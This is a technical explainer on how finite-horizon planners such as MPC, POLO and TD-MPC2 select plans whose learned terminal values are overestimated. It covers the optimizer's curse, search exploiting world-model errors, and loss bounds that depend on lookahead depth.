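# How finite-horizon planners exploit errors in learned terminal values

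## Planning a few steps ahead with an estimated value at the end

A finite-horizon planner chooses an action by simulating many possible plans a fixed number of steps ahead, scoring the results and acting on the plan with the best score. An action's consequences usually continue past the last simulated step, so the planner adds an estimate of the value of everything that comes later, called the terminal value. Versions of this method control power grids, chemical plants and robots, and strong chess programs choose their moves in much the same way. In many recent systems, a neural network trained on the agent's own experience supplies the terminal value, and it rates some states too highly. A planner that compares thousands of plans tends to exploit these errors by choosing plans that lead to the overrated states, which makes its real performance worse.

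### States, rewards and values

This section's terms come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making decisions in sequence. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard setting, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, which for a walking robot might consist of joint angles and velocities. The agent takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor torques. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r_t$. When the state contains everything that affects what happens next, the setting is called a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions.

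The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The effective planning horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 in this case.

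The value of a policy at a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the average return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The optimal value, $V^*(s)$, is the highest average return that any policy can achieve from $s$. The two can differ greatly, since a poor policy may earn a low return from a state where a better policy would earn a high one. The function $Q(s,a)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy.

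An agent that knew $V^*$ exactly would only need to look one step ahead and take the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. But *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) points out that for problems with continuous states, nobody can compute $V^*$ exactly outside a few special cases. Practical agents therefore use an approximation, $\hat V$.

### The H-step objective

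A planner with lookahead depth $H$ searches for the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^H \hat V(s_H).$$

The sum on the left covers the rewards of the simulated steps. The simulated plan ends in state $s_H$, and $\hat V(s_H)$ is the terminal value. The factor $\gamma^H$ discounts the terminal value because the rewards it estimates are at least $H$ steps away. When chance affects the outcome, the planner maximizes the average of the whole expression. The function $\hat V$ may be a hand-written formula or a neural network. Some proposals for training AI systems instead use an overseer's judgment of future prospects.

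For example, let $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Plan A earns rewards of 1 and 1 and ends in a state with an estimated value of 10, so its score is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 \times 10 = 10.0$. Plan B earns 0 and 2 and ends in a state with an estimated value of 11, so its score is $0 + 1.8 + 0.81 \times 11 = 10.71$. The planner chooses B, although B's discounted rewards within the simulation are slightly lower (1.8 versus 1.9).

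Control engineers usually write the same objective with costs in place of rewards and minimize it. Reiter, Ghezzi and colleagues observe in *AC4MPC* that if the terminal cost is exactly the optimal one and the search finds the true minimum, the first action of the best sequence is an optimal action. This holds at every lookahead depth, provided the simulation is also accurate. Depth therefore affects the quality of decisions only when the terminal cost or the simulation is wrong, or the search doesn't find the minimum.

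Game programs such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, use the same structure. AlphaZero trains a position evaluator in advance through self-play. During a game, it searches several moves ahead and applies the evaluator to the positions where that search stops. Bertsekas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, treats this form of play as closely connected to engineering control with a terminal cost.

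### One cycle of receding-horizon control

Most planners of this kind execute only the first action of the plan they choose, then plan again. This is called receding-horizon control or model predictive control (MPC).

Suppose a small robot car is approaching a bend. The planner proposes a batch of candidate sequences, each with $H$ steering and throttle commands. It simulates each sequence from the car's current state, using its model of the car, and adds up the discounted rewards. It then adds $\gamma^H \hat V$, with $\hat V$ evaluated at the last simulated state. The car executes only the first command of the sequence with the highest total, and the planner starts over from the state the car actually reaches.

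The planning cycle has to be fast. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017), Williams, Drews and colleagues ran it about 40 times a second on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, which drove more than 1,700 laps of a dirt track, over 100 kilometres in all.

Constant replanning limits the damage from a poor model, because every cycle starts from a fresh measurement and the simulation can drift for only $H$ steps. It does not protect against a poor terminal value, since each cycle uses the same $\hat V$ with the same errors.

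### What the terminal value buys

Without a terminal value, the planner does not account for anything after step $H$. Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* that too short a horizon produces myopic plans and can make the controlled system unstable, while computation grows at best linearly with the horizon's length. The more accurate the terminal value is, the fewer steps the planner has to simulate.

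*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (Jordana, Kleff and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple example in which a point in a plane has to reach a target on the far side of an obstacle. A short-horizon controller with no terminal value drives the point into a corner of the obstacle, where it stays. With a learned value at the end of the horizon, the same controller steers the point around the obstacle. In a second problem, the controller had to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. With the learned value, the total cost was 4.57 at a lookahead of one step, 4.50 at ten and 4.41 at twenty. Searching twenty steps ahead instead of one reduced the cost by only about 3.5 percent, so the learned value was already providing most of what the controller needed.

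*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (POLO) is the clearest early demonstration on hard tasks. Its agent starts with an accurate physical model and learns only the value function, so the effect of the terminal value can be measured without errors from a learned model. In one task a simulated humanoid had to stand up from the floor, and in the other a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation. In both, the planner with a learned terminal value beat plain MPC at every lookahead depth tested. With a short horizon, the plain planner soon got the humanoid to sit up but then stalled, because no short plan led from sitting to standing. With the learned value, the humanoid could stand up after 96 seconds of simulated experience. The humanoid scores are averages over only three trials, though the advantage is consistent across depths.

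A further test removed the step-by-step rewards. The planner simulated 64 steps, about half a second of movement, and ranked plans only by the learned value of the final state. The humanoid still got up from the floor. Using the same value function greedily gave poor results, and *Plan Online, Learn Offline* concludes that the function was approximate and not good everywhere. So a value estimate too unreliable to use greedily could still be good enough for a planner that looks some way ahead.

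POLO also deliberately biases its terminal value upward. It combines several networks in a way that adds a bonus where they disagree, so that the planner seeks out unfamiliar states and the agent learns their actual value. An inflated estimate is useful for this purpose as long as the agent visits the state and corrects it.

### How a current agent learns its parts

POLO has an accurate model of its world, but most agents have to learn a model as well as the values of states. One widely used design is *TD-MPC2*, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 simulated control tasks with a single set of hyperparameters. Work in 2026 still starts from this family of agents. *Valdi* (2026), for example, changes the form of the value function to simplify training.

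TD-MPC2 uses five networks to plan in a latent space. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers, 512 in the standard version, and simulates how that list changes. It never translates the simulated lists back into images or sensor readings.

| Network | Input | Output | What training aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Observation | Latent state | Latent states from which the next three networks predict well |
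| Dynamics | Latent state, action | Next latent state | The encoding of the observation that really followed |
| Reward | Latent state, action | Reward | The recorded reward |
| Value ($Q$) | Latent state, action | Return | The recorded reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state |
| Policy | Latent state | Action | Actions with a high $Q$, plus some randomness |

The training data are stretches of the agent's own past behaviour, which the planner generated. The dynamics and reward networks learn from facts, since the next observation and the reward are both on record. The value network's target is

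$$q_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bar Q(z_{t+1}, p(z_{t+1})),$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the next latent state, $p$ is the policy network and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the value network. Only the first term is an observed fact. The second is the agent's own estimate, so an error at one state can pass into the target for the state before it. This is temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name. As a precaution TD-MPC2 trains five value networks and uses the lower of two, drawn at random, in each target. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, nevertheless measured large overestimates in TD-MPC2 on tasks with many joints.

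When TD-MPC2 plans, its policy network proposes some of the candidate plans and supplies the action at the final simulated state. The value network evaluates that action to give $\hat V(s_H)$. The terminal value therefore estimates $V^\pi$, the expected return from following the policy network, and not directly the optimal value $V^*$.

The search itself uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). In the basic form that *Sampling at Scale* (2026) sets out, the planner adds random noise to a current plan many times over, simulates each variant, and moves the plan to a weighted average of the variants in which the weight falls exponentially with cost. TD-MPC2 refines this. For each future step it keeps a mean action and a spread. It draws 512 sequences, 24 of them from the policy network, scores every one with the H-step objective and keeps the best 64. If $\phi_i$ is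 the score of the $i$-th survivor, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\tau \phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau \phi_j}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the top scores dominate. The weighted average of the survivors becomes the new mean, and their weighted scatter becomes the new spread. After six such rounds, or eight for bodies with twenty or more action dimensions, the agent executes the first action of a plan drawn from the final distribution. The next decision starts from the same means, shifted forward by one step.

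The agent thus scores roughly 3,000 candidate plans before every action, and each round concentrates the search around the plans that scored well in the previous one. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead ($H = 3$), in tasks where an episode may last 500 decisions and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If rewards were constant, those three steps would account for 3 percent of a plan's score and the terminal value for the other 97 percent. With POLO's 64-step horizon and the same discount factor, the terminal value's share would be about 53 percent. These shares overstate the terminal value's influence on the agent's choice when all the plans end in similar states.

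### Three sources of error

A plan's score can be wrong for three reasons. Write $\hat s_t$ for the states that the planner simulates and $s_t$ for those that would really follow from the same actions, $\hat r$ for the simulated reward function and $r$ for the real one, and $V$ for the true value that $\hat V$ is meant to estimate. In an environment without chance, the score exceeds the plan's true worth by exactly

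$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\hat r(\hat s_t,a_t)-r(\hat s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{simulated rewards}}
+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[r(\hat s_t,a_t)-r(s_t,a_t)\big]+\gamma^H\big[V(\hat s_H)-V(s_H)\big]}_{\text{simulated transitions}}
+\underbrace{\gamma^H\big[\hat V(\hat s_H)-V(\hat s_H)\big]}_{\text{terminal value}}.$$

The first part is error in predicting how rewarding a situation is, and the second is error in predicting where the agent's actions will lead. Together they make up model error. The third part remains even when the simulation is perfect, as in POLO. An incomplete search can also reduce the agent's reward by missing the highest-scoring plan, even if the scores are accurate.

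These sources of error interact. Small transition errors accumulate from step to step and can lead the planner to a simulated state unlike any in the value network's training data, where the network's output may be almost arbitrary. To reduce the effect of model error, Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, the forerunner of TD-MPC2, began training with a one-step lookahead and lengthened it as the model improved. However, a shorter lookahead makes the score depend more on $\hat V$.

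Suppose the simulation in the example above is perfect, but $\hat V$ gives plan B's end state a value of 11 when it is really worth 9. Plan B is then worth 9.09 and plan A 10.0, so this one error makes the planner choose the worse plan. With two plans this may be bad luck, but a real planner scores thousands, each with a different error, and picks the highest score, which favors plans that $\hat V$ overvalues.

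## Why maximizing over plans selects overestimated end states

The learned value of a state is its true value plus an error, $\hat V(s) = V(s) + e(s)$. Suppose the planner's simulation is perfect, so that $e$ is the only source of error in a plan's score. Suppose also that the value network has no general bias, so that the error at the end of any particular plan averages zero over many training runs. A planner that picked a plan at random would then receive, on average, a return equal to that plan's score, while a planner that picked the highest-scoring plan would receive, on average, less than that plan's score.

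### The error of the winning plan

Let $J_i$ be the true return of plan $i$, including everything that follows its last simulated step. Its score is $\hat J_i = J_i + \gamma^H e_i$, where $e_i$ is the error at its end state. Call the plan with the highest score $c$, for chosen, and the plan with the highest true return $b$, for best. Then

$$\hat J_c - J_c \;\ge\; \hat J_c - J_b \;\ge\; \hat J_b - J_b \;=\; \gamma^H e_b.$$

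The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true return than $b$, and the second because no plan has a higher score than $c$. The true returns alone determine which plan is $b$, so its error averages zero, like that of any plan fixed in advance. On average, the chosen plan's score is therefore at least as high as its true return, and strictly higher if the errors sometimes raise another plan's score above $b$'s. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which works for zero-mean errors with any distribution, independent or not.

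Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the name "optimizer's curse" in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. A firm, for example, might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. If the projects are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen project's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two projects, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The average is about 2 with 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011), and about 3.2 with 1,000.

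Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, had found the same effect thirteen years earlier in Q-learning. This method computes a training target for one action from the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. They assumed independent errors spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If $n$ actions are equally good, the target is too high by an average of

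$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

Before discounting, this average overestimation is two thirds of $\varepsilon$ with five actions, and it approaches $\varepsilon$ as the number of actions grows. If the best action's true value exceeds the others by more than $2\varepsilon$, errors cannot change which action is chosen, and the average overestimation is zero. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large overestimates in navigation, where several movements often lead to equally good places, and small ones in games, where few moves are good. Planning for a robot with continuous controls resembles the navigation case, because slightly different motor commands produce many plans with nearly equal value.

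### Disappointment and regret

An agent can score its plans too high and still choose the best one. Disappointment is the amount by which the chosen plan's score exceeds its true return, $\hat J_c - J_c$. Regret is the return the agent loses by not executing the best plan, $J_b - J_c$. (Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for the first quantity.) If a network overrates every end state by 100, the disappointment is $100\gamma^H$ at every decision, but the regret is zero because the plans' ranking doesn't change.

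Only differences in error can mislead the planner. Since $\hat J_c \ge \hat J_b$, it follows that

$$J_b - J_c \;\le\; \gamma^H (e_c - e_b),$$

so the regret is at most the discounted difference between the error of the chosen plan and that of the best one. Any error that the two plans share cancels out. This requires every plan to receive a terminal value at the same depth. If some plans end the episode early, for instance because the robot falls over, an offset of 100 favors the plans that continue.

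Disappointment and regret can move in opposite directions. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, considered three options whose true values lie a fixed gap apart, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. With no gap, the average disappointment is 0.85, its highest value, and the regret is zero because all three options are equally good. With a gap of 1, the disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. The average regret works out at about 0.32. With a gap of 3, the best option wins 98 percent of the time, and both quantities are below 0.1. (The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

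*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a similar distinction for learned simulations. It defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies that the model ranks in one order and the real environment in the other. A model can be exploitable even when its prediction errors are small. The paper proves that in environments with finitely many states and actions, if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The definition also counts reversals too small to matter, and a reversal does no harm if the planner never compares the two policies, so the practical damage depends on which reversals the search finds.

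Some regret is unavoidable, since a planner can only act on the estimates it has. Suppose that true returns vary around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that the errors in the scores are normal with variance $\sigma^2$. If the true returns are also normally distributed, the best guess of a plan's true return is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat J_i - m).$$

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by corrected estimates of this kind. If $\sigma$ is the same for every plan, the correction pulls all the scores toward $m$ by the same fraction and keeps their order. The correction removes the disappointment, but the plan with the highest raw score is still the best choice given the available information.

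The ranking of options can change when some estimates are less reliable than others. A comment under Muehlhauser's essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels add the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to that number, and the highest reads 60. Someone who goes by the labels alone takes the box marked 60 and gets five coins fewer than the first box holds.

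### An example with 10 and 1,000 plans

Value networks have the same problem, because they are usually less accurate in states that rarely occur in their training data. Suppose that nine plans in ten end in familiar states, where the true value is 10 and the network's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest end in unfamiliar states, where the true value is 5 and the error has a standard deviation of 4. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. For simplicity, the plans earn equal rewards along the way, and the terminal value is not discounted.

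With ten plans, the highest score among the nine familiar ones averages about 10.7. The one unfamiliar plan needs an error of about +5.7 to beat that, which happens about 8 percent of the time.

With 1,000 plans, the best of the 900 familiar scores is still only about 11.6, because errors in familiar states are small. An unfamiliar plan now needs an error of at least +6.6 to beat that score. Each of the 100 unfamiliar plans has about a 5 percent chance of such an error, so the chance that at least one beats every familiar plan is about $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99 percent.

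| Plans compared | Unfamiliar plan wins | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 46% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 15.0 | 5.0 |

A planner that chose at random would average 9.5, so searching 1,000 plans is much worse than not searching at all. Predicted returns rise as the search grows, so an engineer who looked only at them would conclude that the planner was improving.

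### Correlated errors and thin tails

The example assumes independent errors, but a neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. At least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they are always the same, in which case the chosen option is not overestimated on average. More generally, if equally good plans have normal errors and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the chosen plan's average error is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large as with independent errors. For ten plans, a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 1.54 standard deviations to 1.09.

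Correlated errors make this failure less common across trained networks but more persistent in the networks that have it. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose that all 100 unfamiliar plans share a single error. There is then one chance, instead of 100, of an overestimate large enough to make the planner choose an unfamiliar plan, so the probability of that choice falls from 99 percent to about 5 percent. But the planner uses the same value network in every cycle, so in those 5 percent of cases it will head for the overrated region repeatedly until further training corrects the error.

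The planner's choice also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that errors in unfamiliar states have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4. If errors are normally distributed and independent, an unfamiliar plan scores highest only about 5 percent of the time among 1,000 plans, but almost always among a million, because a large enough sample contains very large errors. If errors in both kinds of state are instead spread evenly over a limited range, with the same standard deviations, no unfamiliar plan can score above about 8.5 and no familiar plan below about 9.1, so the planner chooses a familiar plan however many it compares. Limiting the range of errors helps only if the largest possible error is smaller than the real difference in value. With a standard deviation of 4, evenly spread errors reach almost +7, and an unfamiliar plan still scores highest nearly every time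 among 1,000.

### Two effects of lookahead depth

A deeper search weakens this selection by discounting the terminal value more, so the error $\gamma^H e$ contributes less to the score. But it also strengthens the selection by bringing more end states, and therefore more errors, within reach.

Suppose the planner has five actions at each step and every sequence of actions leads to a different state. It can reach 5 end states in one step, 125 in three and 3,125 in five. If all these states are equally good and their estimated values have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chosen plan's score is too high by about $1.15\sigma$, $2.5\sigma$ and $3.4\sigma$ respectively, even after discounting.

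With $b$ actions per step, the largest of $b^H$ errors is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2H\ln b}$, so the winning score is too high by about

$$\gamma^H \sigma \sqrt{2H \ln b}.$$

This expression rises with $H$ up to $H = 1/(2\ln(1/\gamma))$, about half the effective planning horizon, and then falls. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the peak is at about 50 steps. For a planner that looks only three or ten steps ahead, each further step therefore adds more overestimation by widening the choice of plans than it removes through discounting. The formula exaggerates this growth for real planners, which score a limited number of candidates, many of them ending in similar states. It also covers only the terminal error, so bounds on the total loss at each depth must include the model error that builds up over a longer simulation.

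Deeper plans can also end in more unusual states, where the errors are larger. Hong, Pajarinen and Peters (2019), in *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learned model with a learned terminal value and warned that freely sampled actions can lead the simulation into states that the real robot could never reach, such as ones that violate physical constraints. The value network has no training data for such states. In their tests, the end states of plans with random actions had about the same estimated value as those of plans from a trained policy network, but the random plans led to lower real returns. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign of overestimation but did not measure the true values of the end states.

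### What happens when the search continues

In the examples so far, the planner picks the highest-scoring plan from a fixed set. Many planners also modify their plans to raise the score, which selects more strongly for overestimated end states. Some follow a gradient, the direction of change in the actions that raises the score fastest.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split this direction into two parts. Their planner minimizes a predicted cost. For a plan $a$, the predicted cost is the true cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$, so the direction of search is

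$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}}(a) = \underbrace{-\nabla_a C_{\text{true}}(a)}_{\text{improvement}} + \underbrace{\nabla_a \epsilon(a)}_{\text{optimism}}.$$

A poor starting plan can be improved a lot, so the first part can dominate. As the plan approaches a true optimum, the first part shrinks toward zero. The second part need not shrink, and the search then keeps changing the plan in whatever direction increases the model's overestimate. A constant error does no harm here because it has no gradient, but even a small error can mislead the search if it changes sharply as the actions change.

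Liu and colleagues measured this on a simulated four-legged robot that walks through a maze toward a goal. The planner uses a model that predicts how images of the maze will change, and it scores each plan by the distance in the model's latent space between the plan's predicted end and the current subgoal. This score is not a learned estimate of return, and its errors come from the model's predicted transitions. The experiment is therefore evidence about how search selects errors in an end-of-plan score, but not about the size of errors in value networks.

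At 720 points in the task, the researchers interrupted the search after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps, executed the current plan from the same simulator state and recorded how far from the subgoal it ended. This executed error was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4, so nearly all the real improvement came in the first ten steps. The predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and executed error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

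In a second test, Liu and colleagues gave the same model eight candidate plans at each of 300 saved states and compared its ranking with the real results. The plans came from completed gradient searches, movements recorded in the training data, and a separate network trained to propose plans for a given goal. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the plans perfectly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real results.

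| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Model picks the best of eight | Average optimism | Executed error of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements | 0.41 | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

A random pick would find the best of eight plans 12.5 percent of the time, so the model ranked the optimized plans no better than chance. This may be partly because eight results of the same search are similar in quality and hard to tell apart. That would not explain why the model's average optimism about them was about nine times its optimism about the recorded movements. The model ranked the recorded movements most accurately, but the ones it chose ended far from the subgoal because they were unrelated to the current goal. A planner needs candidates that are both good and easy for the model to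 compare.

The researchers then built a planner that takes its candidates from the proposal network and improves them only briefly. On one trained model, it solved 84.0 percent of the mazes with no gradient steps, 94.7 percent with two and 90.7 percent with twenty. The original planner, which takes up to 90 steps, solved 72.0 percent. It solved 70.0 percent when given five times as many starting plans at its lowest level.

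Planners that use no gradients can fail in the same way. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of plans, keeps the best and samples the next batch around them. Their planner kept the best 30 of 300 plans in each iteration. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The researchers executed the current plan after every iteration, without replanning. The success rate peaked at 56 percent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

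Predicted costs became less informative as the search went on. After 10 iterations, on average 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. After 20 iterations, only 44 percent was real, so the planner was choosing mostly on model error. The final predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

The effect varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, between 14 and 68 percent of the problems solved at some point in the search were no longer solved by the end. In the other six, the share was at most 8 percent, and in two of those it was zero. Longer search therefore does harm when the model has large errors that the planner can reach, but it is not harmful in itself.

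In Wall, the researchers traced the errors to the training data, where the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the inconsistency by choosing actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the same 30 iterations of search solved 82 percent of the problems and lost only 5 percent of those already solved. They also tried keeping the uncorrected model and adding a "round-trip check", in which a small network infers the actions from the predicted states and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from the inferred ones. This raised the success rate from 39 to 76 percent.

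## How lookahead depth trades terminal-value error against model error

A planner that looks further ahead relies less on its terminal value and more on its simulation. If the simulation is perfect, greater depth reduces the maximum loss that a terminal-value error can cause. If the agent has learned its model, each further step can add model error, and at some depth the added error may outweigh the reduction in terminal-value error. The best depth therefore depends on the size of both errors.

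### The loss with a perfect simulation

Suppose that the simulation is exact, that the planner always finds the highest-scoring plan, and that the terminal value is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the optimal value:

$$|\hat V(s) - V^*(s)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Let $J$ be a plan's true return if the agent behaves optimally after the last planned step. The regret inequality $J_b - J_c \le \gamma^H(e_c - e_b)$ then bounds the return lost in one decision. In the worst case, $\hat V$ overestimates the value of the chosen plan's end state by $\varepsilon$ and underestimates that of the best plan's end state by $\varepsilon$, so the loss is at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$.

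The total loss depends on how often the planner makes such a decision. If the world is deterministic and the agent executes all $H$ steps of each plan, it decides once every $H$ steps. Discounting the cost of each later decision gives

$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma^H+\gamma^{2H}+\cdots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

An agent under receding-horizon control decides at every step. The first action of a plan cannot cost more than the whole plan, because the agent could still complete the plan from the next state. Each step therefore costs at most $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$, and the total is at most

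$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same limit follows from the standard result for one-step planners, $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which *Plan Online, Learn Offline* takes from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. An $H$-step planner picks the action that a one-step planner would pick if its terminal value were the result of an $(H-1)$-step search. Each step of that search shrinks the largest error by a factor of $\gamma$, so the remaining error is at most $\gamma^{H-1}\varepsilon$. Substituting this for $\varepsilon$ gives $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ again.

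The two limits differ greatly at useful depths. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ they are:

| Lookahead depth | Replans after every action | Executes the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 181 | 18.9 |
| 50 | 121 | 3.1 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100. For a planner that replans after every action, the upper bound on loss doesn't fall below 100 until the depth reaches 69, so the bound is uninformative at smaller depths.

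An accurate terminal value can replace many steps of simulation. A planner without one in effect sets $\hat V = 0$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the errors in $\hat V$ range from $-100$ to 0, and one decision can lose up to $100\gamma^H$ in value. This planner needs a depth of about 390 to match the guarantee of a one-step planner whose terminal value is accurate to within 1.

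### An agent that keeps postponing its work

A small example comes close to both limits. At each step an agent either works, which earns 1.8, or waits, which earns nothing. Neither choice affects later rewards, so the best policy is to work at every step, which has a return of $1.8/0.01 = 180$. The state records the agent's last ten actions. The terminal value is 1 too high if the oldest of these was to wait, and 1 too low if it was to work.

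For a planner with a depth of 10, waiting at the first step loses 1.8 but raises the discounted terminal value by $2 \times 0.99^{10} = 1.81$. The highest-scoring plan is therefore to wait once and then work nine times. An agent that executes the whole plan before replanning waits once every ten steps and loses 18.8. An agent that replans after each action faces the same choice at every step, so it always waits and loses the full 180.

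With a depth of 50 and the same terminal value, the result is reversed. The wait now has to come ten steps before the end of the plan, so the best-scoring plan is to work 40 times, wait once and work nine times. An agent that replans executes only the first action, which is always to work, so it loses nothing. An agent that executes whole plans waits once in every 50 steps and loses about 3. Replanning has the larger limit because a terminal error can, in the worst case, spoil every action instead of one action in $H$, but it can still be the better method in a given task.

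### Which planners the published bounds cover

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* describes an agent that replans after each action and gives $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^H)$ as the limit on its loss, but the proof assumes that the agent's first $H$ real steps together maximize the planner's objective. This assumption holds if all of these steps come from one plan. When the agent replans, they come from $H$ different plans and may together score poorly on that objective. The agent that never works is a counterexample, since it loses 180 while the formula gives a limit of 18.9.

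Lin and colleagues use the same denominator, $1-\gamma^H$, in their theorem about planners like TD-MPC2, which also replan at every step. They adapt the result from LOOP, a 2022 planning method by Sikchi, Zhou and Held. TD-MPC2 has a depth of 3 and a discount factor of 0.99. With $1-\gamma^H$, looking three steps ahead instead of one cuts the worst-case effect of a terminal error to 33 percent of its one-step size. With $1-\gamma$, which is correct for an agent that replans at every step, the figure is 98 percent. Lin and colleagues' more cautious claim, that planning reduces the effect by at least a factor of $\gamma^{H-1}$, does hold for such an agent.

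Their theorem has a further term because TD-MPC2's value network estimates the return of its policy network, which can be far from $V^*$. If the network estimates its policy's value to within $\varepsilon_k$, the distance from $V^*$ after long training is at most

$$\frac{1+\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 19,800 times $\varepsilon_k$. The theorem shows that value error matters less as depth grows, but its bound is far too large to predict how much a real agent will lose.

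When state transitions are random, the best fixed sequence of actions may do worse than the best policy, because a fixed sequence cannot react to what happens along the way. The appendix to *Plan Online, Learn Offline* notes that its bound then also requires a search over policies that respond to each new state.

### Adding model error

Lin and colleagues measure model error by $\varepsilon_m$, the largest total variation distance between the real and the simulated distribution of the next state. This is roughly the probability that one simulated step goes wrong. After $t$ steps, the probability that the simulation has left the real path is at most $t\varepsilon_m$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and terminal values between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the model can distort a plan's score by at most

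$$C(H) = \varepsilon_m\Big[R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} t\,\gamma^t + V_{\max}\,H\gamma^H\Big].$$

The sum covers wrong rewards during the simulation. The last term covers the possibility that the planner evaluates the wrong end state. A search that misses the best-scoring plan by up to $\varepsilon_p$ adds to the loss as well. For an agent that replans after every action, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[C(H) + \frac{\varepsilon_p}{2} + \gamma^H\varepsilon\Big].$$

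The published theorem has $1-\gamma^H$ in the denominator here too.

Since $C(H)$ rises with depth and $\gamma^H\varepsilon$ falls, one might expect the limit to be lowest at some intermediate depth. Whether it is depends on $V_{\max}$. With the largest value that the rewards allow, $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the formula simplifies to

$$C(H) = D\,(1-\gamma^H), \qquad D = \frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

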